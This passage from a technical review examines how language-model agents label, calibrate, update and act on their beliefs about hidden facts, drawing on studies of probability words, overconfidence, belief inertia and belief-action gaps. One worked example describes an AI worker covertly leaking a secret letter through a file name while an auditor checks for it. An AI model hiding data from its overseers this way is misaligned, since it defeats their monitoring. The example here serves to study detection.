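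The robot example avoids the problem because its observations contain no noise. Each observation either rules a state out or doesn't, so ordered labels are enough. An agent that has to add up many weak clues needs some measure of how much each clue is worth, which ordered labels don't provide.

### The measured cost of rounding

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made about 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. The people had given percentages. Friedman and colleagues rounded each one to the midpoint of a verbal category and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. The table gives the average increase for several sets of categories:

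| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | ICD 203's seven ranges | Seven equal ranges | Three equal ranges | Two equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentages are large partly because many of their forecasts were close to perfect. A 99% forecast of an event that happens has a squared error of 0.0001. ICD 203 rounds this forecast to 97%, which raises the error to 0.0009, and seven equal ranges round it to about 93%, which raises it to about 0.005. ICD 203 does better than equal ranges because its categories at the two ends are narrow. Its categories for "likely" and "unlikely" are wider, which made a majority of the forecasts slightly worse.

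An ordinary forecaster loses almost no accuracy when limited to seven well-chosen probability words, and a very good one loses somewhat more. The average superforecaster could reliably use about eleven categories. A belief model that estimates probabilities poorly would gain little from a finer scale.

This result understates how much rounding can harm an agent, for two reasons. Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast once, after the person had settled on a number, whereas an agent that keeps only a list starts each update from the rounded value. The Brier score also doesn't depend on the decisions people or agents make using the forecast. In the Tiger problem with the 70% sensor, rounding 0.927 to 0.875 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.003, but it changes the agent's decision.

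Singh and colleagues tested how using fewer labels affects an agent's success by training a version of Agent-BRACE with two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown", instead of seven. Average success across three kinds of game fell from 72.8% to 68.3% with the smaller language model and from 79.3% to 65.3% with the larger one. In the cooking games, however, the smaller model did almost equally well with two labels (58.0%) and seven (58.5%). The comparison shows that some gradation helps, but it doesn't show whether seven labels are enough.

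### When the loss changes a decision

The missing links between claims don't matter for claims the agent has settled. If A is certain, the upper and lower limits on P(A and B) both equal P(B), so the separate probabilities determine the joint probability exactly. In a game where the agent can look inside a chest, each look removes some of the uncertainty that the list represents poorly.

For claims that remain uncertain, whether the links between them matter depends on how the rewards combine. Suppose the agent with three rooms to search earns 10 for every key it finds. Searching all three is worth 10 on average under each of the three distributions, because each room contributes 10/3. If only the first key earns a reward, the same search is worth 10, 7.0 or 3.3, depending on the distribution. Links matter when success depends on a combination of facts, or when the agent can change its plan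 after each discovery.

A coarse label is harmless for a choice between two actions if the break-even point lies outside the label's range. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 10 instead of 100, an agent that puts the probability of the tiger being behind one door above 0.5 should open the other. Every probability that counts as "very likely" would then lead to the same choice. When the break-even point falls inside the range, the expected loss from a wrong choice grows with the gap between the best and worst outcomes. In the Tiger problem that gap is 110, so each percentage point between the probability and the break-even point adds 1.1 to the loss. With a penalty of 10, each point would add 0.2.

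The main risk also depends on how accurate the observations are. In most text games they are accurate, so stalling is unlikely, and the more serious risk is that the list omits a link, such as which key opens which chest. An agent tracing an intermittent software fault faces something more like the Tiger problem with a weak sensor. A single passing test is little evidence that the fault is gone, and the agent may need dozens of runs to decide. Its list should include the number of runs and failures, because a label such as "likely" can stay the same while the evidence builds up.

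## How well models' stated uncertainty matches the truth

A list of claims loses information even when every label is correct, and a language model can also choose the wrong label. Most research on this problem compares the confidence models state in their answers to factual questions with whether those answers are right. Few studies test labels on hidden facts in an environment. The most direct test, in a chess variant with a secret king, found extreme overconfidence in the main model it studied.

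### Four quantities

Suppose a belief model writes "The cookbook is in the kitchen: almost certain". Four quantities matter in judging this label:

- **Stated probability:** what the label stands for, here about 95%
- **Consistency:** how often the model would name the kitchen if a program ran it many times on the same input
- **Frequency:** how often claims with this label are true
- **Justified probability:** how likely the claim is, given everything the agent has observed

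A label is faithful if its stated probability matches how consistently the model gives the same answer, and calibrated if it matches how often such claims are true. Suppose a game places a cookbook in one of four rooms at random, but the model names the kitchen every time because cookbooks are usually in kitchens. The label "almost certain" is then faithful but badly calibrated, because the claim is true in only a quarter of games. A label of "25%" would be calibrated but unfaithful, because the model never names another room.

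A calibrated label can still differ from the justified probability, which Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, calculate exactly for simulated cases. In one of their tasks, an auditor checks whether an AI worker has leaked a secret letter. In half of the cases, the worker leaks it by putting it at a fixed position in an otherwise random file name. Suppose the auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters, and the letter at that position is one of those eight. A leak always produces such a match, while a random letter produces one 8/26 of the time. Bayes' rule therefore gives a probability of

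0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 8/26) ≈ 0.76

If the letter is not one of the eight, the probability of a leak is 0. A model that answered 50% in every case would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it would never state the justified probability.

The models in this test have to learn such rules from solved examples, and more examples don't always help. When the task was to predict peer-review decisions, the error of GPT-5.6 Luna's probabilities (measured by relative entropy) roughly doubled, from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. The error of Jev, a model built to output probabilities, fell from 0.248 to 0.203.

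### Early studies of stated confidence

Singh and colleagues cite three earlier papers as evidence that models can state their uncertainty reliably. All three mainly tested answers to questions. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, in words or as percentages, in its answers to elementary mathematics problems. The model remained reasonably calibrated on types of problem it had not been trained on.

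Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested models' confidence stated as percentages and as phrases, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted the phrases to numbers using either a survey of 123 people or the model's measured accuracy when it used each phrase. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that Tian's team found that training on human preferences improved the calibration of models' stated percentages but worsened the calibration of their internal word probabilities.

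According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models were often overconfident but that more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

### Words, numbers and rival answers

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared confidence stated in words with confidence stated as numbers, using four newer models and three sets of open-ended questions. It measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can reduce this error to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every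 answer. Wang and Zhang therefore also measured ranking, the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

The table gives averages over the four models and three sets of questions, with one reply per question:

| What the model states | Calibration error, in points | Ranking | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a percentage | 23.5 | 0.72 | 0.245 |
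| Two answers with a percentage for each | 21.0 | 0.75 | 0.226 |
| Several answers with percentages that add up to 100 | 14.1 | 0.77 | 0.169 |
| One answer with a phrase | 25.4 | 0.70 | 0.252 |

Phrases did worst on all three measures, but only slightly worse than a single percentage. Some of the phrases' calibration error may come from the fixed table that converted them to numbers. Making the model divide its confidence among rival answers helped much more than replacing words with numbers. The prompt for dividing confidence also includes a "none of the above" option, so the model can give some probability to answers it hasn't thought of.

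Agent-BRACE's prompt doesn't ask its belief model to compare alternatives, so the model can label it "probable" that a key is in the kitchen without rating the other rooms. A developer could make the model compare them by requiring a bullet for each room and one for "somewhere else".

Averaging confidence over five replies reduced the calibration error for phrases to 14.6 points, but an agent would have to generate five replies instead of one at every step.

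Individual models differ widely from the averages. Qwen3-4B, about the size of Agent-BRACE's models, answered only 26% of the questions in the hardest set correctly when it stated its confidence in phrases, and its calibration error was 64 points. GPT-5-mini answered 94% of the easiest set correctly, with an error of 5 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, also found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

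### Fifteen models compared with random guessing

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state a probability that their answer was right. A person who guesses at random and always says "25%" has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models scored worse. The last column of the table shows what each model would have scored by stating its own overall accuracy every time, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

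| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

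The table lists the two models with the best scores and the five that scored worse than 0.1875. That cutoff makes some of the five look worse than they are. A random guesser is wrong three-quarters of the time, so always saying "25%" is fairly safe and scores 0.1875, while a model that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" scores 0.24. Claude Opus 4.1 scored better than it would have by always stating its own accuracy, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the only model in the table that scored far worse than it would have by always stating its own accuracy.

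A quarter of the questions asked for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. These questions resemble an agent's hidden facts more closely than mathematics problems do. The best models were slightly underconfident on them, as they tended to give a confidence of 25% but guessed right more often than that. They could therefore identify when they had no evidence, at least when the question made this obvious.

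### Training models to hedge faithfully

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to match their words to their consistency:

1. The model answers each training question ten times.
2. A second model checks how many of the other nine answers contradict each answer.
3. A program chooses a phrase for the resulting level of consistency, such as "very likely" for 80–90%, and another model works it into the answer.
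4. The original model trains on these hedged answers.

The method can be used without knowing which answers are correct. A faithfulness score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's consistency. On a test of little-known facts, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. Training raised the score to 0.78. Versions trained to output numbers and a different set of phrases reached 0.81 and 0.80, so the exact vocabulary mattered little.

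The model answered only about 22% of these questions correctly, and its answers often changed from one attempt to the next. After training, it labelled a third of its answers "impossible", which warns the reader not to trust them. The training doesn't produce this warning when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their models can still be confidently wrong.

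Some overconfidence seems to arise when a model reports what it knows. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a small predictor, called a probe, on models' internal activations to estimate whether their answers were right. The probe's estimates had almost no calibration error, while the models' stated confidence was too high and distinguished right from wrong answers less well. The activations therefore contained information about the models' errors that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

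### Several claims in one answer

Most studies use one confidence value for one short answer, whereas a belief list has a label for every claim. Eikema and colleagues, for example, leave longer texts to later work, and more than 98% of the answers in their training data contained a single claim.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained models to hedge individual statements within long answers. Training started with summaries of several sampled answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward hedges that matched how often the statements were correct. This task is closer to what a belief model has to do, but the statements were about general knowledge.

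*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) asked models for the probability that the main claim in each of their answers was correct. Their confidence averaged 87%, close to their accuracy of 83%, but the calibration error was 13.9 points. Overconfidence on some claims and underconfidence on others partly cancelled out in the average. A separate checker tested the claims in each answer and used the share that passed as its confidence, which reduced the error to 9.3 points.

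### Agents that predict their own success

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, studied multi-step tasks rather than questions, including household tasks in ALFWorld. At each step, a seven-billion-parameter agent stated how likely it was to complete its task. Before training, its stated confidence predicted success poorly. In a probe of 64 ALFWorld tasks, it said exactly 50% at the first step of every task.

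Hathidara then rewarded the agent for completing tasks and for stating probabilities close to the outcome, using the Brier score. In ALFWorld, the calibration error over all steps fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the exact reward. Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. (Failed attempts were longer and so supplied more steps.)

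The agent also became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail. In ALFWorld it didn't become detectably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, but in TextWorld it improved at this in the first few steps. These predictions concern the agent's own success, so they don't show whether it could correctly label a claim such as "The key is in the cellar".

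### A hidden king in chess

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, directly tested beliefs about a hidden fact. The study used Regent Chess, in which each player has one secret royal piece, the Regent, and loses if the opponent captures it. The king starts as the Regent. From their fourth turn, players can secretly transfer the role to another of their pieces, and they can do so again after 15 more moves. The program records each transfer, so Joshi could check every stated belief after the game.

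On each turn, the model received the board, its own past moves and the identity of its own Regent. It gave a move and a short list of squares where the opponent's Regent might be in a single reply, with a probability for each square and a remainder for all the other pieces. The opponent was a simple program with fixed rules. The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played 80 games in two batches.

This model sometimes captured a piece after giving it a probability above 50% of being the Regent. The piece was the Regent in 0 of 22 such captures in the first batch and 1 of 40 in the second. If the model had been calibrated, it would have been right in more than 31 of the 62.

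At captures, the model's Brier score was 0.1445, worse than the 0.0203 for a uniform guess across the opposing pieces. The uniform guess can't identify the Regent, but it scored well because captured pieces were seldom the Regent. With 16 opposing pieces on the board, it gives each one a probability of about 6%, so its squared error is about 0.004 when the captured piece is not the Regent.

Captures are also a biased sample, because pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be the Regent. A model whose probabilities were right on average across all pieces could therefore be overconfident about the ones it captured. That overconfidence would still be partly an error, because the model had information about which pieces were exposed, and a justified probability would take that into account.

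Joshi also scored every square the model named on every turn with a valid reply, which removes the bias from captures. Once the Regent could have changed, the model still did worse than the uniform guess, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. The gap widened later in the game. This measure leaves out many turns, because the share of valid replies fell from 86% in the model's first 25 turns to 48% in the next 25.

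The model may have had little chance of finding the Regent. No predictor that Joshi tried reliably beat a uniform guess, even one with access to the game's internal records, because the opponent transferred the role at almost random times. The study therefore shows that the model was overconfident, since it should have given every piece a low probability, but not that a better reasoner could have found the Regent.

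The samples for other models are much smaller:

| Model | Correct captures when confidence was above 50% | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a larger output limit | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4 of 8 | 22–79% |

Only the first and last rows differ clearly from each other. The last two rows are compatible with good calibration, so the extreme result applies to one model, which was the worst calibrated of the 15 in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. Joshi argues that poor general calibration can't explain the result, because 99% of the Brier gap at captures came from captures above 50% confidence. But the Brier score would concentrate the gap there for any overconfident model, because a wrong claim adds 0.81 to the total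 at 90% confidence and only 0.01 at 10%.

Joshi also cites the 15-model test as evidence that the problem spans three laboratories, but the five models that did worse than random guessing came from two laboratories, Anthropic and Google.

Winning a game doesn't show that a model's beliefs were accurate. In one game, the model gave a 70% probability that the Regent was on one square and 20% that it was on another, and gave no probability to a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, so the model won.

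### From questions to hidden states

Some findings about question answering probably also apply to hidden states. Comparing rival answers should help whenever a model has to divide its confidence among them, whether they are cities in a factual question or rooms in a game. Small models that are overconfident about facts they learned in training are unlikely to be well calibrated about the state of a game.

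Consistency across repeated runs is weaker evidence of truth for an agent than in a question-answering test, where each repeated answer starts from the question alone. A belief model starts from its own previous list, so if that list wrongly places a key in the kitchen, every run may copy the mistake. Training for faithfulness would then teach the model to label the claim "certain". Repeated runs would be more informative if each started from the full history, but this is impossible if the program has discarded it.

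An agent's prompt also changes at every step, and calibration can depend on the prompt even when the question stays the same. Ulmer and colleagues had six commercial models answer the same 250 trivia questions while playing different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration varied drastically between roles. A belief model's calibration in isolated situations may therefore not predict its calibration in a long game.

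The largest difference is that a belief model chooses its own claims. It can fill its list with things it has just seen, whereas a model in a question-answering test can't avoid the hard questions because the researcher chooses them. Suppose a belief model lists eight true claims about things it has just seen, labelled "confirmed", and two claims about unseen rooms, labelled "probable". If "probable" stands for 75% but such claims are true only a quarter of the time, their average Brier score is 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Over all ten claims, the score is only 0.09, about the same as the best models scored in the 15-model test. Researchers therefore need to score claims about unseen facts separately.

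## Whether models revise stated beliefs and act on them

A list of labelled claims helps an agent only if the agent updates the list after new observations and acts on it. Language models often keep a belief that the latest observation contradicts, or change one far more than the evidence warrants, and their actions often don't fit the beliefs they have stated.

### Observations that change nothing

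In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) report that the main failure in unsuccessful ALFWorld runs is that agents neglect what they have observed. For example, an agent looking for a knife in a simulated household goes to a countertop and is told that a knife is there, but then reasons that it still needs to find one and searches somewhere else. They collected 100 cases from agents trained on expert demonstrations or with reinforcement learning.

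To measure what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. They subtracted the difference the model showed for the same question without any history, which removed any general leaning toward one answer. They then set the sign so that a positive value meant a correct belief. They asked at three points:

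1. Before the agent acted, the value was near zero, so the agent had no strong belief.
2. After it acted but before the reply, the value was strongly negative. The agent expected a particular result, and it was wrong.
3. After the reply, the value rose slightly but stayed negative.

Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. It persisted in 95% of the cases when they showed the agent only the last two turns, so a long history doesn't explain it.

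The cases were chosen because the agent's reasoning had ignored the observation, so a wrong belief at the third point is almost guaranteed. The second point is more informative because it shows that the mistake began as an expectation about the agent's own action. In a separate check, the answer to the question matched the agent's next piece of reasoning more than 90% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then added a description of the true state to the history. The agents' beliefs became correct, and their success rates rose markedly. The researchers conclude that the agents could reason well enough once they had the right belief. But the description may have included more than the observation the agents had neglected, so some of the improvement could come from the extra information.

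Belief inertia could harm an agent more if the agent keeps only a list of beliefs and not its history. The agents in this study kept their histories, so they could still use the observation of the knife later. Agent-BRACE's belief model receives each observation once. If it leaves "The location of the knife is unknown" in the list when the knife appears, the policy model still has the knife in its current observation, but at the next step neither model has a record of it.

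### Comparing the result with the expectation

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent write what it expected, compare that with the observation, and then write a new belief in ordinary prose. The table shows success rates on unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments:

| Agent | ALFWorld, without and with the check | ScienceWorld, without and with the check |
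|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 47.6%, 49.8% | 57.8%, 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on demonstrations | 50.7%, 56.7% | 13.7%, 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with reinforcement learning | 70.8%, 79.1% | 52.8%, 70.8% |

The agents with the check also read a short belief instead of the full record of observations, so the check may not account for the whole gain. MEM1, which replaces the history with notes but has no check, scored 64.9% on the unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, so about two-thirds of the rise from 52.8% to 70.8% may come from the shorter memory.

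The model also writes its expectation with the new observation already in its prompt, so it could adjust the expectation to fit. Writing the expectation before the program carries out the action would prevent this but require an extra model call. Agent-BRACE's belief model would need a different prompt for either approach, because its current prompt omits the last action.

### Updates that are too large

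Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found that Llama-3.1-70B updated its stated beliefs too little in response to its opponent's actions in two-player poker. They compared 1,084 of these beliefs with two exact calculations, one based only on the cards and the other also on how the opponent had played. The beliefs were slightly closer to the cards-only calculation. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, while the exact figure was 66%.

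The model changed its beliefs, but the changes were three to six times too large and almost uncorrelated with the changes Bayes' rule required (r ≈ 0.06). Ilanyan and Jain also use the term "belief inertia", but they mean that the size of an update hardly depends on the strength of the evidence, whereas in the ALFWorld cases the beliefs barely changed.

An agent that always revises its beliefs by the same amount can overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that a chest is locked. A weak clue that is 1.1 times as likely if the chest is locked should raise this to 52%, while a strong clue that is 50 times as likely should raise it to 98%. If the agent moves up one label in ICD 203's scale each time, it writes "likely" in both cases, which is too high after the weak clue and too low after the strong one.

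Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, overreacted. The models chose batches of experiments from published datasets and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. One task, for example, was to find the best combination of ingredients and temperature for a chemical reaction. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each option being part of the best combination.

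The researchers tested these beliefs without calculating the correct ones. A rational agent can't predict whether its next observation will raise or lower its probability, because if it expected a rise it would already have raised the figure. The Tiger problem illustrates the test. After one report of "left", the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, so the chance that the next report is also "left" is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The table compares an agent that follows Bayes' rule with one that counts every report twice and one that gives every report half its proper weight:

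| Agent | Belief in "left" after one "left" | After a second "left" | After "right" instead | Average after the second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Counts reports twice | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Gives reports half weight | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Only the first agent's later belief equals its current belief on average. The overreacting agent's confidence tends to fall, and the underreacting agent's tends to rise. Akke and colleagues found overreaction in every model and on all six datasets where they measured beliefs. The first update was about three times as large as the later ones, which were closer to what the test requires.

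Errors in reading a model's beliefs can produce the same pattern, because a figure that is too high by chance will tend to be lower at the next step. The researchers corrected for this and checked the correction on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly. The agent appeared to overreact before the correction but not after it. However, the correction assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated, which may not hold if GPT-5-mini repeatedly misreads the same kind of reasoning.

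In these studies, models sometimes revised their beliefs too little and sometimes too much. Akke and colleagues note that earlier research found models relying too heavily on their prior beliefs when they reasoned about forecasts without new data, and overreacting to weak evidence in card-drawing tasks. In Akke and colleagues' own task, which combined prior knowledge with a few noisy results, the models overreacted. In ALFWorld, the agents didn't accept the answer even though it was explicit in the observation.

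In the Tiger problem, an agent that overreacts to evidence writes "almost certain" after one report and may open a door when the expected value of doing so is −6.5. An agent that underreacts by giving each report half weight reaches 0.97 only when one side leads by four reports instead of two, so it loses reward by listening for extra reports. Coarse labels can cause a similar delay even if the model applies Bayes' rule perfectly. If the agent never updates, a false claim can remain "almost certain" indefinitely.

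### How updates change during a game

A model can update its beliefs well at first and become less responsive to evidence later. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game with hidden information. In one kind, the model repeatedly plays against an opponent who may be either of two types. In one example, type 1 chooses action A 28% of the time and type 2 chooses it 63% of the time. Seeing A should therefore multiply the odds of type 1 by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44, and seeing B should multiply them by 0.72/0.37, or about 1.95. Starting from even odds, the probability of type 1 should fall to 31% after A or rise to 66% after B.

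The researchers compared these correct changes with the model's actual ones. If bₜ(1) and bₜ(2) are its probabilities for the two types after round t, the two quantities are

actual change = log[bₜ(1) / bₜ(2)] − log[bₜ₋₁(1) / bₜ₋₁(2)]

correct change = log[P(action | type 1) / P(action | type 2)]

The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation, across many games, between the model's belief updates in a given round and the updates Bayes' rule prescribes. It is 1 if they match perfectly in direction and relative size, and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that always moved half as far as it should would also score 1, so the researchers separately report a slope. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means they are too small.

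Sobotka and colleagues measured a model's verbal beliefs by asking it, and its internal beliefs by training a probe to predict the hidden fact from its activations at the moment it chose an action. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the verbal ones in four of five tasks, and in early rounds their updates were much closer to Bayes' rule.

Coherence then declined for both internal and verbal beliefs. For internal beliefs, it fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the two-action game and by the third turn of the other two games, a form of poker and a word game with a secret player. Llama's slope also fell from about 1 to below 1, so the model increasingly underreacted to new evidence. The coherence of newer models' verbal beliefs declined too, but more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering.

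The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on thousands of games with known answers, while the models were not trained to state beliefs. To test whether the probe was inferring the opponent's type itself, the researchers trained the same kind of predictor directly on the moves and payoffs. It did no better than chance. The activations therefore contained information the model had computed, although this doesn't show that the model used it.

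A belief model passes on only what it writes, so if its activations contain a better estimate than its words, that estimate is left out of the list. The decline over time may be different for Agent-BRACE because its belief model doesn't read a growing history. Errors can still carry over from one list to the next, as in ABBEL.

### Actions that don't fit the belief

A model may also have a good belief and choose the wrong action. In the two-action games, the right choice requires only a short calculation. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

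| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If the model gives the opponent a 70% chance of playing A, then playing A would earn the model 0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 5.3 points on average, and playing B would earn it 7.2, so it should play B.

Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action given each model's own beliefs. In about 95% of games, taking that action would have earned more than the model's actual play. Llama achieved only about a third of the possible improvement from random to optimal play. Acting optimally on its internal beliefs would have achieved 96% of the remaining improvement. The pattern was the same for verbal beliefs.

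Part of the problem was that Llama preferred the letter A. When A was the best action, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was best, it gave B a much lower probability. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

These models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Newer models do better. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have helped GPT-5.4 mini in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also reports a "knowing–doing" gap between models' reasoning and their actions.

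In the chemistry and biology tasks, by contrast, stated beliefs and actions largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.76 between the probability a model gave an option and how strongly its chosen batch favoured that option. But although the models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, models without tools did not make more novel choices when they wrote more about exploring. A model can therefore act on its beliefs about which option is best and still choose experiments poorly suited to learning more.

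Good actions don't prove that a model used its beliefs either. Llama chose the best action 94% of the time in the version of the game where its activations revealed least about the opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have reacted directly to the opponent's past moves.

### Measuring the belief-action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 runs in which gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so the agent didn't have to remember anything. The researchers trained probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door, before and after it reasoned about a move.

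They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from the agent's moves how much it valued each state. This method searches for values that make the observed choices likely. If the agent keeps moving from one cell to a particular neighbour, the method gives that neighbour a higher value than the alternatives.

If b(s) is the agent's probability for state s and V(s, a) is the inferred value of the state that action a leads to from s, the belief-action gap for a chosen action a is

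gap = maxₓ Σₛ b(s) · V(s, x) − Σₛ b(s) · V(s, a)

where x ranges over all available actions. In the Tiger problem, an agent with one action left and a belief of 0.85 has a gap of 5.5 if it opens the door (worth −6.5) instead of listening (worth −1). The gap doesn't include the loss from not knowing where the tiger is, which the researchers measure separately.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though the rate at which the probes identified the agent's exact position fell from 35% to 13%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

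The size of this fall is uncertain. The researchers fitted separate values to the moves made before and after reasoning. These values correctly predicted 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Values that predict the moves better also make those moves look more reasonable, so some of the fall may come from the better fit after reasoning.

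Other results give more direct evidence that models don't always use the information they have. In three cases the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as it reasoned. In 66 of the 161 times it switched from a best move to a worse one, all six of its answers about the current state stayed correct.

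When the researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-favourite move was correct, the model almost always switched if it was still undecided, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when it had given its eventual choice a probability of at least 0.95. Adjusting its activations toward a particular move worked only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random adjustment. This suggests that a written list could influence the policy model, but the added sentence named a move, whereas Agent-BRACE's list contains only claims about the environment.

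### Does a written list close the gap?

If an agent gives its policy model only the list of beliefs and the latest observation, the model can't ignore the stated beliefs by reacting to older history instead. But it can still choose an action that doesn't fit the list. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the internal beliefs into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably and the preference for A became weaker, but the models still didn't consistently earn more.

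Splitting the agent into a belief model and a policy model can also hide part of the gap. In a single model, an accurate internal estimate can affect the action even if the model never states it. A policy model has no access to the belief model's activations, so anything missing from the list of beliefs is lost. The policy model's actions might then be fully consistent with the list even though the list is poor.

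Akke and colleagues' study gives some support for withholding the history. They removed past results from the prompt but let the model use a statistical tool that had learned from them. The model then chose uncertain options more often, and its choices more closely matched its stated intention to explore, although the effect on overall performance was mixed. The statistical tool kept track of the data, so the result doesn't show that a list of beliefs written by a language model would work as well.

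A test should measure the two links separately. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem has heard "left" twice and has one action left. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 6.7 and listening −1, so a wrong choice loses 7.7. The label in the list may be correct ("almost certain") or too weak ("likely"), and the policy model may or may not choose the best action for that label:

| Label for "The tiger is on the left" | Action | Loss due to the label | Loss due to the action | Total loss |
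|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | open the right-hand door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| almost certain | listen | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| likely | listen | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 |
| likely | open the right-hand door | 7.7 | −7.7 | 0 |

The second and third agents lose the same amount for different reasons. In the last row, the policy model ignores a label that is too weak, and the two errors cancel. An agent's score alone would not distinguish this case from the first, where both models work properly.

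Researchers could also edit the list while keeping the goal and the observation the same. Changing "almost certain" to "likely" should make the policy model listen instead of opening the door, and changing "left" to "right" should make it open the other door. Rewording a claim without changing its meaning should not change the action. To test the belief model, they could keep the old list and vary the stated accuracy of the new report. A report described as 95% accurate should change the label more than one described as 55% accurate.

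## Training and testing an agent on labelled claims

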